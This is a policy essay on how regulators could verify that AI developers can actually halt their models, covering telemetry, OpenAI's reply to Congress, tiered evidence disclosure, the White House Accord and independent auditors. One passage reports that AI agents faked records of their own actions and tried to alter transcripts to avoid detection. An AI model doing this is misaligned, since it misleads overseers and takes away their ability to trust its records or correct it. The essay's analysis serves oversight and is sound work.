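
Cloud partners should answer the regulator directly, just as a client's bank replies directly to a financial auditor. If the regulator asks a partner to confirm that it runs Release 3 in ten deployments, a busy clerk can agree without looking anything up. A request to list every place where the partner stores or runs weights with a given fingerprint takes some work to answer, and the answer may include an eleventh deployment.

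The AI Kill Switch Act would let the government use telemetry, among other methods, to verify a halt. For a live feed, the security chip in each machine could sign a report every minute that includes the fingerprint of any weights in memory. After a halt, the reports should keep arriving and show that no weights are loaded. If they stop, the regulator cannot tell whether the machine has halted or somebody has disconnected it from the feed. A live feed is most useful for catching a restart when no inspector is there, such as at night or a week later.

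Under federal law, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to a US government agency can go to prison for up to five years. That threat could discourage signers from looking for problems they would then have to report. A regulator could reduce this effect by treating mistakes that developers report themselves much more leniently than mistakes that inspectors find.

### What OpenAI sent to Congress

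OpenAI's letter to Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui shows the difference between a description and evidence. In August, Casar led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach. In their letter, they complained that the company had not released the relevant logs (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). Casar (2026) dates OpenAI's reply to 31 August, while Constantin dates it to 2 September, the day Casar answered it.

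Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) describes three measures in OpenAI's reply to lawmakers, none of which came with evidence that would let a regulator test it.

| What OpenAI told the lawmakers | What would let somebody check it |
|---|---|
| Engineers are developing "automated shutdown capabilities" | The design, a planned completion date, and later the log of an automatic stop |
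| The company will monitor its AI systems' actions more closely | The share of staged attacks that the monitoring detects, and how quickly staff respond |
| Models now have more difficulty reaching the internet during safety tests | The results of an outsider's attempts to get out of the test environment |

The first of these is the weakest, because a tool still in development cannot halt anything. The third is about a change OpenAI had already made, so an outsider could have tested it that week.

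OpenAI did not include a log of the hack. It referred the lawmakers to a conference talk, a blog post, assessments by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. Casar called this insufficient. The outside investigators had six days of supervised access, did not see all of the models' output, and could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July.

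OpenAI did not begin its slow shutdown of the models until 19 July, so the investigators had no chance to check it. Most of what the public knows about how long the models kept running comes from OpenAI.

The logs would also need checking. According to Casar, the investigators found agents faking records of their own actions and trying to alter transcripts to avoid detection. A regulator would first have to ask which logs an agent could have changed. Casar also listed questions that OpenAI had left unanswered, including whether it had identified every unauthorised action by the models, and on what basis. A developer should likewise be able to say whether its list of deployments is complete, and how it knows.

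Neither Casar nor Reuters reports why OpenAI left out the logs. A record of a successful hack can contain working attack methods, stolen passwords and another company's data, which could all be reasons to withhold it. Anthropic also declined to send its logs, according to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), from Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues more generally that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training.

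These are good reasons not to publish a log, but much weaker reasons to withhold it from a few cleared officials who read it in a locked room.

### Evidence that would help an attacker

Evidence about a halt can be just as sensitive. A complete list of deployments would show a thief where to find the weights. The names of duty staff and the procedure for recognising a genuine order would help somebody forge one. The list of deployments that the developer cannot halt may be the most dangerous to disclose, because it shows where copies would keep running after a halt.

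The developer can prepare the evidence in three versions.

| Version | Contents | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Number of deployments in each group, halt times, test dates, exclusions, the observer's name | Anyone |
| Regulator's | Operators, regions, contract terms, a report on every failed test | Named officials |
| Inspection room | Machine addresses, duty contacts, the way partners authenticate an order, raw logs | Cleared inspectors, who take no copies away |

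The documents can stay in the inspection room while the regulator keeps a hash of each, so the developer cannot change one unnoticed between visits. Holding only hashes also protects the regulator, because an agency that held the locations of every frontier model's weights would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

However, a developer can easily use secrecy as an excuse to withhold too much. Cryptographers have long held that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By that standard, a developer should be able to publish the general design of its halt mechanism and keep only the credentials, contacts and locations secret. Disclosing that 150 of 195 halts had an outside observer, for example, informs the public a great deal while helping an attacker very little. When a developer does withhold something, it should state what kind of information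 it removed and let an outsider confirm the reason. Anthropic's August risk report fell short of this because readers could not tell which security controls the withheld caveats were about.

Anthropic's answer to the problem is to give outside evaluators deep access and have them publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. This could work well for a halt if the evaluators examine whether the developer could carry one out. The main American agreement on outside auditors doesn't clearly require them to.

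### Whether the White House Accord covers halting

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
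2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives reports.

The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to" hold the board committee's first review of compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

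Neither deadline, as reported, covers halting a model. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes controls that monitor alignment so that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A company with good monitoring could meet both deadlines even if it had no way to stop the model at a partner's data centre.

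The audits could still cover halting indirectly. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes the auditors' task more broadly, as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended. An auditor could reasonably argue that a model that keeps running after a stop order does not. Each company writes its own January standards, so it could also include halting in them. But it could just as easily leave halting out, and an auditor checking the company against those standards would then have no halting requirement to test.

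Developers can settle this most simply when they hire the auditor. A developer that signs an auditor in December can add a clause that lets the auditor choose which deployments to test, order halts without warning, question cloud partners directly and publish the results. A regulator who later receives an audit report under the accord should read its scope before its conclusion, because a clean report on monitoring is not evidence that the developer can halt its model.

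### Who the auditors are

Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. It has started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

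OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November and says this meets its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choices, which include METR, but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that the chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Access matters for a halt because an assessor who sees only the documents that staff select cannot search for an unlisted deployment. OpenAI's earlier record gives some reason for caution. In a letter of 9 September, published by his office (2026), Senator Blumenthal referred to reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of the summer's failures.

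METR's work at both companies could help a regulator compare them. It also shows how few organisations do this work, which would make it hard for a developer to replace an evaluator that a regulator no longer trusted. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in the risks of advanced AI. An evaluator with such ties might be harder on a developer than a commercial firm that hopes for next year's contract, so the developer's opponents and supporters will distrust different kinds of auditor.

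Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. The question is fair, although Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain if the government required accreditation. Accreditation could set minimum standards for auditors' independence and methods, but a poor standard would give weak audits official approval.

Halting may be one of the easier things to audit. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This makes it much harder to judge whether a model is deceptive, but ordinary engineers can check whether a machine has stopped running a model. They need to know data centres and cloud contracts, and an organisation that is excellent at testing models may have few people who do. A developer could therefore hire an engineering firm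 to check the halts and keep its existing evaluators for the model.

A government inspector, unlike a hired auditor, would not depend on the developer for fees, but a White House that wanted a company punished or protected could put pressure on the inspector. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, which is supposed to be independent, have been reporting informally to a White House office. When the government both orders a halt and checks it, the developer should have the right to bring its own outside observer, and the inspector and the observer should both sign the record of which machines stopped and when.
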